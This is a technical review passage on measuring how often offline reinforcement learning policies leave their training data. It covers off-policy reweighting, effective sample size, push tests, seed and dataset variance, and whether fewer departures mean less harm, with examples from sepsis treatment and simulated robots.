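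### Reweighting recorded trajectories

The last option is not to run the policy at all. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) uses sepsis treatment to explain off-policy evaluation, which estimates how good one policy is from data that another produced. Researchers usually use it to estimate reward, but it works for any count they can make on a recorded trajectory.

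Each recorded stay $i$ gets a weight that shows how much more likely its treatments would have been under the new policy:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \widehat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i.$$

If $f_i$ is the share of OOD windows in the stay, $\widehat{R}$ estimates the OOD state rate. If $f_i$ is 1 for a stay with any departure and 0 otherwise, $\widehat{R}$ estimates the share of patients who ever depart. The method needs no simulator because the start-state and transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio.

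It becomes unreliable when the two policies differ a lot. In the earlier example, the policy always gives the large dose, which clinicians give at 10% of steps. A recorded stay with large doses in all of the first five windows has a weight of $1/0.1^5 = 100{,}000$, and all other stays have a weight of zero. About 83% of datasets with 18,923 stays contain no stay with this sequence, so the estimated share of patients who receive it under the policy is 0%. If there is exactly one such stay, the estimate is 100,000/18,923, or 528%. The estimates average out to the correct 100% over many datasets, but each one is either 0% or at least 528%.

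More refined methods can also produce impossible values. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses doubly robust estimates, which combine the weights with a learned Q-function. The true values in its setting lie between −1 and 1, but the paper notes that the estimates can fall outside this range.

More records would eventually solve the problem in this example, because the sequence is rare but possible. They don't help if the policy takes an action that clinicians never take, because no recorded stay then contains that action or the states that follow it, and reweighting can only use recorded data. Some methods avoid the long product of ratios by weighting individual states instead of whole trajectories, but they can't weight a state without records either. Reweighting can therefore estimate visits to the rare recorded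 states that a detector labels OOD, but it misses departures that don't appear in any record.

The expected average of the weights is the probability that clinicians could have followed the policy's whole course of treatment. If the average is reliably 0.7, then in about 30% of rollouts the policy takes an action that clinicians never take, although nothing shows what happens to those patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports weights rescaled to an average of one, which makes it easy to see whether a few stays carry most of the weight but removes this evidence of how often the policy leaves the data.

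### How reliable a reweighted estimate is

The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of patients if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) calculates it for a policy that chooses anti-clotting drugs after a stroke. The records of 44,894 patients had an ESS of 93.6, or 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. Weights that large arise easily, since a ratio of 5.6 in each of 20 windows multiplies to about that size.

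With an effective sample size (ESS) of 93.6, an estimated departure rate of 10% would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for 44,894 equally weighted patients. A low ESS is a sign that the policy's treatments differ from the clinicians', so reweighting is least reliable for the policies most likely to leave the data.

Researchers often cap the weights to steady the estimate. In the example of the five large doses, a cap of 10 changes the estimate from 528% to 0.05%, which is steadier but still far from 100%. The stroke study also capped its weights at 10, then compared a doubly robust estimate of the policy's value with one from the learned Q-function alone. The two differed by 0.055, more than the study's tolerance of 0.02. After the study adjusted the reward for confounding (sicker patients receiving different drugs), the difference was 0.007.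 Such agreement is weak evidence, because a doubly robust estimate with small weights relies mostly on the same Q-function.

A high ESS can also mislead. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, which reports a test on 500 sepsis patients, notes that a policy identical to the estimated behaviour policy has an ESS of exactly 500. Every ratio is then one, even if the estimate doesn't describe what clinicians do, so the paper rightly doesn't count this as validation. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole patients 500 times, which accounts for the similarity between windows from the same patient. But it doesn't refit the models for each resample, so the intervals leave out any error in the models.

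The choice of evaluation method can decide which policy looks best. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied considerably with the evaluation metric and the definition of the decision process, and in some cases random baselines beat them. The experiments measured performance, not departures from the training data, but there's no reason to expect departure rates to be less sensitive. Departure rates from a learned simulator and from reweighting shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

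### Pushing a policy out on purpose

A policy can have a low OOD state rate because it rarely leaves its data or because it returns quickly. Suppose it leaves with probability $a$ at each step inside and returns with probability $b$ at each step outside. In long rollouts, its OOD state rate approaches

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The rate is 1% in both of the following cases. With $a = 0.1\%$ and $b = 9.9\%$, the policy seldom leaves the data but stays out for about ten steps each time. With $a = 1\%$ and $b = 99\%$, it leaves ten times as often and is nearly always back one step later.

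Ordinary rollouts give little information about how well the first policy returns to the data. In 1,000 rollouts of 20 steps, it leaves the data only about 20 times, and several of those rollouts end before it could come back. If the researcher pushes it into an OOD state at the start of every rollout, all 1,000 rollouts can show whether it comes back.

The researcher can apply a push by overriding the policy's actions for a few steps, as the stuck engine command does in the LunarLander benchmark, or by starting the rollout in an unfamiliar state, as *RAD* does. In a simulator, the researcher can also change the state directly. Adding noise to the sensors is a different test, because the policy receives unfamiliar readings while the robot may still be in a familiar state.

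After the push, a detector has to confirm that the state is OOD. The researcher then lets the policy run without further pushes and counts the steps until the state returns to the training distribution and stays there for a while, since a rollout can cross the boundary several times. The researcher also repeats the push with a passive controller, to avoid crediting the policy with a recovery that would have happened anyway. A pendulum with friction, for example, comes to rest without any control. Mao and colleagues report that SCAS, their method for correcting OOD states, makes policies more robust to such disturbances.

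A policy trained to stay inside its training data may not learn to return after leaving it. The guardian's cost in GMB-CPO gives the policy a reason to return, because every further step outside adds to the cost. But as the policy gets better at staying inside, it has fewer outside steps to learn from, and those steps come from a simulator that is least reliable there. A policy could therefore have a very low OOD state rate and still act almost at random after the first unexpected event.

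The measured rate of return also depends on the push used. Random noise in every variable produces states that the policy might never reach by itself, so the rate of return after artificial pushes can differ from $b$. Repeating the test with pushes of several sizes and kinds shows which ones the policy can return from.

For medical policies, the difficulty is again where to run the test. Nobody can push a patient into an unfamiliar state. A nearest-neighbour simulator copies recorded states, so it would undo any push at the next step, and every policy would seem to return to the data at once. Researchers can use hospital records to measure how quickly clinicians brought patients who arrived in rare conditions back to more common ones. For some variables, no treatment can do this. A patient's cumulative fluid total never falls, so once it exceeds every recorded total, the patient remains outside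 the data for the rest of the hospital stay, whatever the policy does.

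## How departures differ between methods and between seeds

Yan and colleagues trained policies on the sepsis records with four methods, each with and without the guardian, using five random seeds for each version. CQL and its variant CCQL learn directly from the records, while MB-TRPO and MB-CPO learn in the nearest-neighbour simulator. A G in front of a name marks the version with the guardian. The two versions of a method differ only in the guardian, so comparing them should show how much it changes where a policy goes.

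### Forty plots without a rate

The preprint's main evidence on departures is a t-SNE plot for each of the eight versions and five seeds, with the states the policy visited drawn over the recorded ones. Yan and colleagues see the unguarded policies diverge significantly from the data, while the guarded ones stay close to it. They report the same pattern for all five seeds, but the preprint gives no OOD state rate for any policy or seed. Their NeurIPS slides list the shift in states as "Improved by Guardian", also without a rate. In the published abstract, they claim to handle OOD cases significantly better than the baselines, but they give figures only for mortality and reward.

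The plots are ambiguous enough that the preprint describes them in two ways. Its main text counts CQL among the policies that diverge significantly from the data. An appendix cites the same plots for the claim that CQL's states stay close to standard care, and says patients' courses are much more stable under CQL than under MB-TRPO and MB-CPO. Both descriptions could be true. If, for example, CQL spent 15% of its steps in OOD states and MB-TRPO spent 80%, CQL would stray much more often than clinicians but much less often than MB-TRPO.

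The appendix also has box plots of single variables at each of the 20 steps, which compare states more directly. Under MB-TRPO, patients drift further from the usual course as the stay goes on. Mechanical ventilation fluctuates, scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a measure of consciousness) move away from the clinical norm, and the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air becomes less and less stable. Unlike the t-SNE plots, the box plots show when a difference builds up, but they can miss unusual combinations of variables. For example, a small cumulative fluid input and a large cumulative urine output are each common, but hardly any patient can have both.

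### Similar doses, different states

The preprint does give numbers for actions. Its model concordance rate is the share of recorded windows in which the policy's doses lie within a set distance of the clinician's. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five seeds:

| Method | Concordance without the guardian | Concordance with the guardian |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.789 ± 0.006 | 0.909 ± 0.003 |
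| CCQL | 0.827 ± 0.003 | 0.827 ± 0.004 |
| MB-TRPO | 0.00004 ± 0.00006 | 0.571 ± 0.003 |
| MB-CPO | 0.00004 ± 0.00006 | 0.549 ± 0.003 |

Yan and colleagues write that the guardian significantly improved concordance for all the methods, but for CCQL it made no difference.

The policies rank differently by concordance than they do in the plots. CQL gave doses like the clinician's in 79% of windows and GMB-CPO in only 55%, but of the two, only CQL's states lie outside the data in the plots. CCQL and GCCQL matched the clinicians equally often, but only GCCQL's states stay near the records. If that reading of the plots is right, measuring a policy's actions in recorded states is a poor way to predict which states it will reach. One reason may be that a policy can match most doses and still err in the same direction whenever it doesn't match, so its errors add up in the patient's cumulative fluid.

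A mismatch isn't necessarily an OOD action, since another clinician might have chosen the same dose for a similar patient. The measure also combines the fluid volume and the vasopressor dose into one distance. If both are in raw units, the fluid volume dominates the distance, because from one window to the next, clinicians change it by about 648 and the vasopressor dose by only about 4.

The standard deviation of concordance between seeds is at most 0.006, so the choice of seed hardly affects it. Seeds may affect OOD states more, because small differences in dosing can accumulate over 20 windows. A mean and standard deviation also don't show the result for each seed. The unrounded figures for MB-TRPO and MB-CPO are both 0.04 ± 0.055 thousandths, which would result if two of five seeds had a concordance of 0.1 thousandths and the other three had zero.

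### What the five seeds change

For each seed, Yan and colleagues randomly divided the stays into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They call this five-fold cross-validation, but that term usually means five test sets that don't overlap and together cover all the data. Because the five divisions are independent, about a third of the stays ($0.8^5 \approx 33\%$) never appear in a test set. Two training sets share 60% of their stays on average, so policies with different seeds learn largely from the same patients.

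The seed that sets the data split usually also sets the initial weights and the batch order. When it does, the data split and the training change together, so we can't tell from the spread over seeds how much each contributes.

Everything else stays fixed across seeds: the hospital database, the 18,923 stays, the 13 variables and the four-hour windows. If the evaluation simulator uses the complete dataset, as described in one passage of the preprint, every seed shares the simulator too. A simulator error that moves rollouts back towards the data, or away from it, would then appear in all five sets of plots, so agreement between the plots would not be evidence against such an error.

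### Actions just outside the data

Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026), in *RAMAC*, study departures in actions. Their method learns the whole distribution of total reward that may follow an action and maximises the average of its worst part, for example the worst tenth. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). A second term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so that training minimises

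$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is high when the policy gives recorded actions a low probability, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}$ is the negative CVaR, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them.

Some earlier methods take an action from a copy of the behaviour policy and then shift it by a learned amount, up to a fixed maximum. Fukazawa and colleagues show that this can produce OOD actions even if the copy is perfect, because the shift can push an action near the edge of the familiar range beyond it. Suppose that in some state clinicians give 0 to 4 units of a drug, all doses equally often, and that the learned shift is always one unit upwards. The policy then gives 1 to 5 units, and the 25% of its doses above 4 units are OOD. If the clinicians' doses instead fall into two ranges, 0 to 2 and 8 to 10 units, the same shift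 makes 50% of the policy's doses OOD, because it pushes some doses past the upper edge of each range.

Fukazawa and colleagues argue that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ suppresses OOD actions. For a behaviour policy that never takes OOD actions in a given state, one can see this from the inequality

$$\delta \;\le\; 1 - \exp\left(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi)\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the learned policy's probability of an OOD action and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the learned policy predicts the recorded actions. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ lowers this divergence. A divergence of 0.05 allows at most 4.9% OOD actions, but one of 0.5 allows up to 39%. The researcher doesn't choose the divergence directly, since it depends on $\eta$ and on how much the CVaR can gain from unusual actions. The main version of the method also minimises a denoising error in place of the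 exact $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$, so the inequality applies to it only approximately.

To check their analysis, Fukazawa and colleagues run OOD-action detectors on Stochastic-D4RL, a version of the robot benchmark with random outcomes. An action detector has to compare an action with those recorded in similar states. It could, for example, find the 50 nearest recorded states and measure how far the action lies from the closest action taken in them. This gives an OOD action rate, which cannot be converted into an OOD state rate. The comparison is also less reliable once a policy is in an OOD state, because even the nearest recorded states are far away. Researchers therefore need to state whether they measured an action rate in recorded states or during rollouts.

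### Steering back to familiar states

Other methods train a policy to return to familiar states from unfamiliar ones. SDC (2022), OSR (2023) and SCAS (2024) create unfamiliar states by adding random noise to recorded ones, then train the policy to reach next states like those that followed the behaviour policy's actions. SDC and OSR differ in how they measure the distance between the two policies' distributions of next states. OSR and SCAS also rely on a separately trained dynamics model. SCAS steers the policy towards familiar states with high value.

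Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that matching the behaviour policy's next states is too strict, because any state with enough data around it would do. Their method, DASP, rewards a policy for reaching states of high density:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,Q(s,a) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\,R(\hat s,a)\right].$$

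Here $s$ is a recorded state, $\hat s$ is the same state with noise added, and $R$ scores how familiar the next state is likely to be. A variational model predicts the next state and estimates its density. The method clips the score at a threshold, so the policy gains nothing by reaching states more familiar than the threshold requires.

As printed, the formula for $R$ has the wrong sign. It uses the model's training loss, which is higher for unfamiliar states, so maximising it would drive the policy away from the data. The reported scores are higher for familiar states, so the experiments presumably used the negative of the loss.

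Jiang and colleagues tested the score by taking one step from recorded states, either with a well-trained policy or with random actions. They computed the next state both with the true dynamics and with DASP's own model:

| Robot | Policy, true dynamics | Random, true dynamics | Policy, DASP's model | Random, DASP's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Hopper | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
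| Walker2d | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

This compares states directly, and the score separates the two kinds of action on all three robots. The learned model inflates the gap somewhat, most on Walker2d, where it rises from 0.12 to 0.17. A researcher who has only a learned model, as in medicine, might therefore overestimate how much one policy improves on another.

The average score isn't a rate, because an average of 0.5 could mean that every next state scores 0.5 or that half score 1 and half score 0. The scores also cover only a single step from a recorded state, whereas departures in a rollout can build up over many steps. Random actions are an easy comparison, since two competing training methods would differ much less.

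### Scores after a push

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues used outside forces to push the simulated robots into states missing from the medium datasets. They averaged the results over four seeds. This table compares OSR and DASP under the largest force:

| Robot | Score, OSR | Score, DASP | Loss, OSR | Loss, DASP, as printed | Loss, DASP, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 50.8 | 54.6 ± 4.2 | 24.3% | 20.5% | 22.4% |
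| Hopper | 94.7 | 89.5 ± 2.4 | 10.2% | 15.8% | 17.6% |
| Walker2d | 88.6 | 89.1 ± 4.6 | 13.1% | 14.4% | 18.0% |

"Loss" is the percentage by which a push lowers the score. For OSR and the two other methods in the test, the printed losses agree with the unpushed scores that Jiang and colleagues list elsewhere. For DASP, the printed losses imply unpushed scores of 68.7, 106.3 and 104.1, but the list has 70.4, 108.6 and 108.6. The last column uses the listed scores. OSR's loss is smaller than DASP's in seven of the nine combinations of robot and force as printed, and in eight with the listed scores. Jiang and colleagues describe the two methods' losses as comparable and stress DASP's higher scores, but a policy that starts with a higher score can still end with one even if the push lowers its score by a larger percentage.

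The discrepancy may also indicate how much results vary between training runs. If the lower figures come from another batch of four runs, two batches with the same method differ by 4.5 points on Walker2d. The reported standard deviation of 2.7 between seeds implies an expected difference of about 1.9. A change of settings between the batches would explain the gap just as well.

On HalfCheetah, DASP's 3.8-point lead over OSR is weak evidence of a real difference. There are no standard deviations for OSR, but if its scores vary between seeds as much as DASP's, the standard error of the difference (the typical distance between the estimated and true difference) is 3.0 points. On Hopper, the same assumption gives a standard error of 1.7 points, and OSR's lead of 5.2 points is about three times that.

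Scores seem to vary more between seeds under stronger forces. Between the slightest and the largest force, the standard deviation of DASP's score rises from 1.2 to 4.2 on HalfCheetah, from 0.2 to 2.4 on Hopper and from 0.7 to 4.6 on Walker2d. This would make sense, because the data constrain what a policy does in familiar states, while its behaviour in unfamiliar ones depends more on chance events in training. But scores also varied more with no force than with a slight one, and with only four seeds, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the reported one.

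Tuning can also add to a method's lead. Jiang and colleagues tried seven values of the weight $\alpha$ on each robot and used the best one in the main comparison. On Walker2d, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 gave a score of 108.6, while 0.01 gave 101.6 and 0.1 gave 100.0, so the peak may be partly luck. If all seven values were equally good and each average had a standard error of 1.35 points, the highest average would still be expected to be about 1.8 points too high. Hospitals couldn't tune a policy this way because it requires running the policy in the real environment.

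A score after a push doesn't reveal how long the robot stayed outside its data. It may have returned at once but lost speed, or kept its speed while remaining in OOD states. The five kinds of evidence therefore measure quite different things:

| Evidence | What it measures | Gives an OOD state rate? |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE plots from Yan and colleagues | states, over whole rollouts | no |
| Concordance from Yan and colleagues | actions, in recorded states | no |
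| OOD-action detectors used by Fukazawa and colleagues | actions | no |
| Density scores from Jiang and colleagues | states, after one step | no |
| Scores after a push from Jiang and colleagues | reward, after entering unfamiliar states | no |

### Where the variation comes from

"Five seeds" can refer to very different experiments, depending on what the seeds control.

| Source of variation | What changes |
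|---|---|
| Data-generating seed | which data are collected |
| Data split | which of the collected data the policy trains on |
| Training seed | initial weights and batch order |
| Rollout randomness | start states, random actions and random responses |

These sources are nested. Each dataset can have several splits, each split several trainings, and each training many rollouts. With $d$ datasets, $s$ splits per dataset, $t$ trainings per split and $r$ rollouts per training, the variance of the average OOD state rate is

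$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{d} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{ds} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{dst} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{dstr}.$$

Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that one source of variation adds when the sources above it are held fixed. Every term is divided by the number of datasets, but only the last is also divided by the number of rollouts. A million rollouts of one policy can therefore measure that policy's rate almost perfectly but provide little information about the method that produced it.

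Suppose the standard deviation of a method's OOD state rate is 4 percentage points between datasets and 2 points between trainings on the same dataset. Leave out splits and rollouts. A researcher who can afford 15 trainings could divide them up in several ways:

| Design | Standard error expected from the observed spread | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trainings on one dataset | 0.5 | 4.0 |
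| 3 trainings on each of 5 datasets | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 training on each of 15 datasets | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With one dataset, the researcher sees only the variation between trainings and computes a standard error of $2/\sqrt{15} = 0.5$. This is correct for that dataset alone, but it doesn't show how the method would do on another one. All 15 trainings share whatever is unusual about the dataset, so the standard error across datasets is $\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2/15} = 4.0$. Dividing the 15 trainings among five datasets reduces it to $\sqrt{4^2/5 + 2^2/15} = 1.9$.

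Repeated splits of one dataset, as in the sepsis study, recover only part of the variation between datasets. Suppose each training set is a random 60% of the stays. For a quantity that behaves like an average over the training patients, 40% of the variance between independent datasets of that size appears between splits. The other 60% doesn't, because all the splits come from the same stays. In the example, the variance between datasets is 16, so 6.4 appears between splits and 9.6 doesn't. With five splits and one training run on each, a researcher would report a standard error of $\sqrt{(6.4+4)/5} = 1.4$ points, while the true one is $\sqrt{9.6 + (6.4+4)/5} = 3.4$. These figures are only a rough guide, because a policy's OOD state rate isn't a simple average over patients.

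Rollout randomness is probably the smallest problem in the sepsis study. A test set has about 3,785 patients. At an OOD rate of 10%, the standard error from rollouts would be about 0.1 percentage points if all windows were independent, and 0.5 if each patient spent either the whole stay or none of it in OOD states. If both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, rerunning a patient produces the same rollout.

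### When no seed departs

An average can also hide the occasional training that goes badly wrong. Call a policy a departing one if its OOD state rate exceeds the held-out baseline by more than some margin set in advance. If a share $p$ of training seeds produces departing policies, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent seeds is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is

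$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the policies from five seeds all stay inside their training data, up to 45% of all seeds could still produce a policy that leaves it, at a one-sided 95% confidence level. It takes 29 seeds without a departing policy to bring this upper limit below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

More rollouts don't lower this limit, because they only add information about the same five policies. Results from one dataset also don't show how many seeds would depart on another. Training on five random splits of the same stays falls somewhere between changing only the seed and changing the dataset, because the splits vary the training data but share most of the patients.

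How much a rare bad seed matters depends on how people use the method. A hospital that trains one policy and tests it thoroughly needs to know how that policy behaves. If the hospital retrains every month on new records, it also needs to know how often the method produces a bad policy.

### A design that separates method and seed

In a robot simulator, a researcher can run the behaviour policy with, say, five data-generating seeds to get five independent datasets. Training all eight versions from the sepsis study three times on each dataset would take 120 training runs. The researcher should either fix every method's settings beforehand or tune all the methods equally on separate datasets.

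Each dataset needs its own detector and held-out baseline, because the aim is to measure whether a policy leaves the data it was trained on. The detectors should be of the same type, with the same settings and thresholds that exclude the same share of data, and none should be the one that served as the guardian. All policies should start from the same states. Researchers can then compare how far each policy's departure rate exceeds the baseline for its dataset.

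The most useful comparison is between methods on the same dataset. If a dataset has large gaps, every method trained on it will probably have a high rate, and subtracting one method's rate from the other's removes this shared effect. For two methods, the variance of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_{MD}^2}{d} + \frac{2\sigma_T^2}{dt},$$

where $\sigma_{MD}$ is the standard deviation of the true difference from one dataset to another. The formula leaves out rollouts and assumes that both methods vary equally between trainings. $\sigma_D$ no longer appears in it.

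Here are invented results for one method with and without the guardian, as percentage points above the baseline:

| Dataset | Unguarded, three trainings | Unguarded, mean | Guarded, mean of three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 9, 9 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 12, 15, 12 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 9, 13, 11 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

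The two groups of five means overlap widely. If a researcher ignores the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the guardian's effect is −1.3 to 9.7 points, so the guardian might make no difference. Using the five paired differences from the same training runs narrows the interval to 1.5 to 6.9 points.

The table also shows how much of the variation is between datasets and how much is between trainings on the same dataset. For the unguarded method, the average variance within a dataset is 4.2, so the standard deviation between trainings is about 2.0 points. The five dataset means have a variance of 15.7. Training noise accounts for $4.2/3 = 1.4$ of that, which leaves 14.3, or a standard deviation of 3.8 points between datasets. Treating the 15 unguarded trainings as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 for their average, but the correct value is 1.8.

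The guardian's measured effect ranges from 2 to 7 points across datasets, and part of that range is also training noise. If the guarded trainings vary as much as the unguarded ones, noise accounts for 2.8 of the measured effect's variance of 4.7. The remaining 1.9 suggests that the true effect varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, although five datasets are too few to estimate this precisely.

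Pairing by training seed helps much less. Two versions trained with the same seed may start from the same weights, but they soon diverge during training. CQL and MB-CPO use random numbers for such different purposes that pairing their runs by seed doesn't help.

How many trainings each dataset should get depends on costs. If a new dataset costs $c_D$ and a training $c_T$, the most precise estimate of one method's average rate for a given budget comes from about

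$$t = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_D}\sqrt{\frac{c_D}{c_T}}$$

trainings per dataset. With standard deviations of 4 and 2 points, three trainings per dataset are the best choice only if a dataset costs about 36 times as much as a training. If a dataset costs four times as much or less, one training is enough for the average, though a researcher needs at least two on some datasets to estimate $\sigma_T$ at all.

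Hospital researchers can't generate new datasets, but they can divide the patients into five groups of about 3,785 stays each. Because the groups would share no patients, a method's results on one group would be nearly independent of its results on another. Smaller datasets have more gaps, however, so the measured departure rates would probably be higher than for a policy trained on all the stays. Resampling whole stays with replacement keeps the dataset at full size, but the same patient can then end up in both the training data and the held-out baseline unless the researcher sets the held-out patients aside first.

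Either way, the groups share one hospital's patients and treatment habits. To measure how departures vary between hospitals, researchers would have to train on records from several hospitals, with $d$ as the number of hospitals.

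## Whether fewer departures mean less harm

An OOD state rate, however precise, counts unfamiliar states, not harm. Some people would rather measure harm directly with a safety cost, which needs no detector, bump width or held-out baseline. Clinicians can also debate whether 92% is the right limit for oxygen saturation, but a density threshold means little to them. And if two policies cause equally little harm, there is no obvious reason to prefer the one that looks more like the records.

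### Counting broken limits

Benchmarks for safe offline learning already measure harm by comparing a safety cost with a budget. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses 15 tasks from DSRL, a collection of datasets recorded from simulated robots. Each step has a safety cost, and the sum over a run is its episodic cost. The budget is 20 for tasks where robots must not run too fast and 25 for tasks where they must steer around hazards. A recorded run is unsafe if its episodic cost exceeds the task's budget, and a policy is safe if its expected episodic cost is within that budget.

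The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. With a budget of 25, a policy with zero cost in 90 runs and a cost of 200 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 20, so it counts as safe although a tenth of its runs exceed the budget eightfold. A policy with a cost of 26 in every run counts as unsafe, as does each of its runs. Haroon and Fleming's main method keeps the mean cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, but they put the probability that a single run exceeds its budget at 22.4%, pooled over all the tasks. For patients, the share of stays with serious harm matters at least as much as the mean.

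### Familiar and unfamiliar, harmful and harmless

A state's familiarity and its safety can combine in four ways:

| | Within the safety limits | Outside the safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | a stable patient on a usual dose | a patient with low oxygen, like many in the records |
| **OOD state** | a patient who recovers faster than any recorded one | a patient with more fluid than any recorded one, whose oxygen is falling |

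The OOD state rate adds up the bottom row, and the rate of harm adds up the right-hand column. They have only one cell in common. If a policy spends a share $r$ of its steps in OOD states, and $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of familiar and OOD steps that break a limit, the overall rate of harm is

$$h = (1-r)\,h_{\text{in}} + r\,h_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose 10% of familiar steps and 30% of OOD steps are unsafe. Cutting the OOD state rate from 15% to 5% then lowers the share of steps that are unsafe from 13% to 11%. Even a policy that never left its data would have a share of 10%.

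This assumes that $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ stay the same, but training can change them too. If a guardian stops a policy from curing patients unusually fast, the patients spend more time in states that are familiar because many sick patients have been in them, and $h_{\text{in}}$ rises. A researcher who has a detector and a safety cost can fill in all four cells without further rollouts. An excessive dose may take several windows to do its damage, so the count should include limits broken within, say, the next five windows.

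### Harm inside the data

A policy can stay close to its training data and still do a lot of harm. Haroon and Fleming trained policies to copy everything in each DSRL dataset, which is about the most direct way of staying close to the data. These policies exceeded the cost budget on 13 of the 15 tasks. The mean cost was 106 on HalfCheetah, against a budget of 20, and 159 on one navigation task, against a budget of 25.

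Copying hospital records can also cause less obvious harm. Sometimes a patient's family and doctors decide to stop treatment, and the records then show a very sick patient, a falling vasopressor dose and a death. The 13 state variables in the sepsis study don't include that decision. A policy that copies these records may therefore reduce the dose for an equally sick patient who wants full treatment, and a detector would not flag the state or the dose as unusual.

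One remedy is to clean the data first. Haroon and Fleming do this without a safety cost for every step. Someone looks at pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A network then learns a value $V(s)$ for each state, so that the probability of clip $A$ being judged safer than clip $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\sum_{s \in A}V(s) - \sum_{s \in B}V(s)\right]\right)}.$$

A recorded run's score is the average of $V$ over its states. The method keeps the runs that score above a threshold and trains a policy to copy them.

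To choose the threshold, someone checks 200 randomly drawn runs and notes only whether each exceeded its budget. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 runs. The method first considers the 300 with the highest scores (the top 15%), and about 30 of the 200 checked runs will be among them. If more than a quarter of the 300 were unsafe, the chance of seeing so few unsafe runs among the 30 would be at most about 8% for four or fewer and about 18% for five or fewer. With an accepted error of 10%, the method therefore certifies the selection only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. After a success, it tries a lower threshold, and it stops at the first failure. If the top 15% fail, it falls back on a cautious selection that it labels uncertified.

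The method guarantees at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe. This is different from the chance that an issued certificate is wrong. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the calibration 2,000 times on data from Ant, a four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate less than 1% of the time, and every one was wrong. If the method certifies a dataset in 20% of calibrations, the guarantee allows up to half of those certificates to be wrong.

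The certificate also covers only the training data. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the resulting policy had a mean cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. The result varied so much between the five seeds that the 95% margin was about as large as the mean. Copying only runs within budget, which requires a label for every run, still gave unsafe policies on three tasks. One reason is that some of these runs are just under the budget, so a small copying error can take the policy over it.

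Still, cleaning the data greatly improved the results of CDT, a method that reads the safety cost of every step and aims for a given total. When trained on all the data, CDT exceeded the budget on eight navigation tasks, however low the researchers set its target. They then retrained it on certified selections from the four tasks where the selection method had issued a certificate, two of which were among those eight. All 36 runs produced policies within budget. Staying close to the data can therefore work well once someone has removed most of the harm. However, the robots were all simulated, and the benchmark's own cost function replaced the human judge.

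### When staying inside the data is enough

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the theoretical case for relying on the data. It shows that a pessimistic learner, one that assumes the worst about anything the data lack, behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\; V_{\tilde r}^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_\mu}^\pi \le 0.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, whether or not it is correct, and $c_\mu$ is 1 for state-action pairs outside the support of the data and 0 otherwise. The learned policy meets the constraint approximately, and more closely as the learner becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows.

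Safety depends on the data covering only safe states, since the constraint itself isn't defined in terms of harm. Under that condition, a policy can cause harm only by leaving the data, so its rate of harm can't exceed its rate of departures. There must also be a safe policy that stays within the data's support. For the policy to perform well despite a wrong reward, the data must also have a "positive bias", which roughly means that any policy that stays within the data and does well by the wrong reward also does well by the right one.

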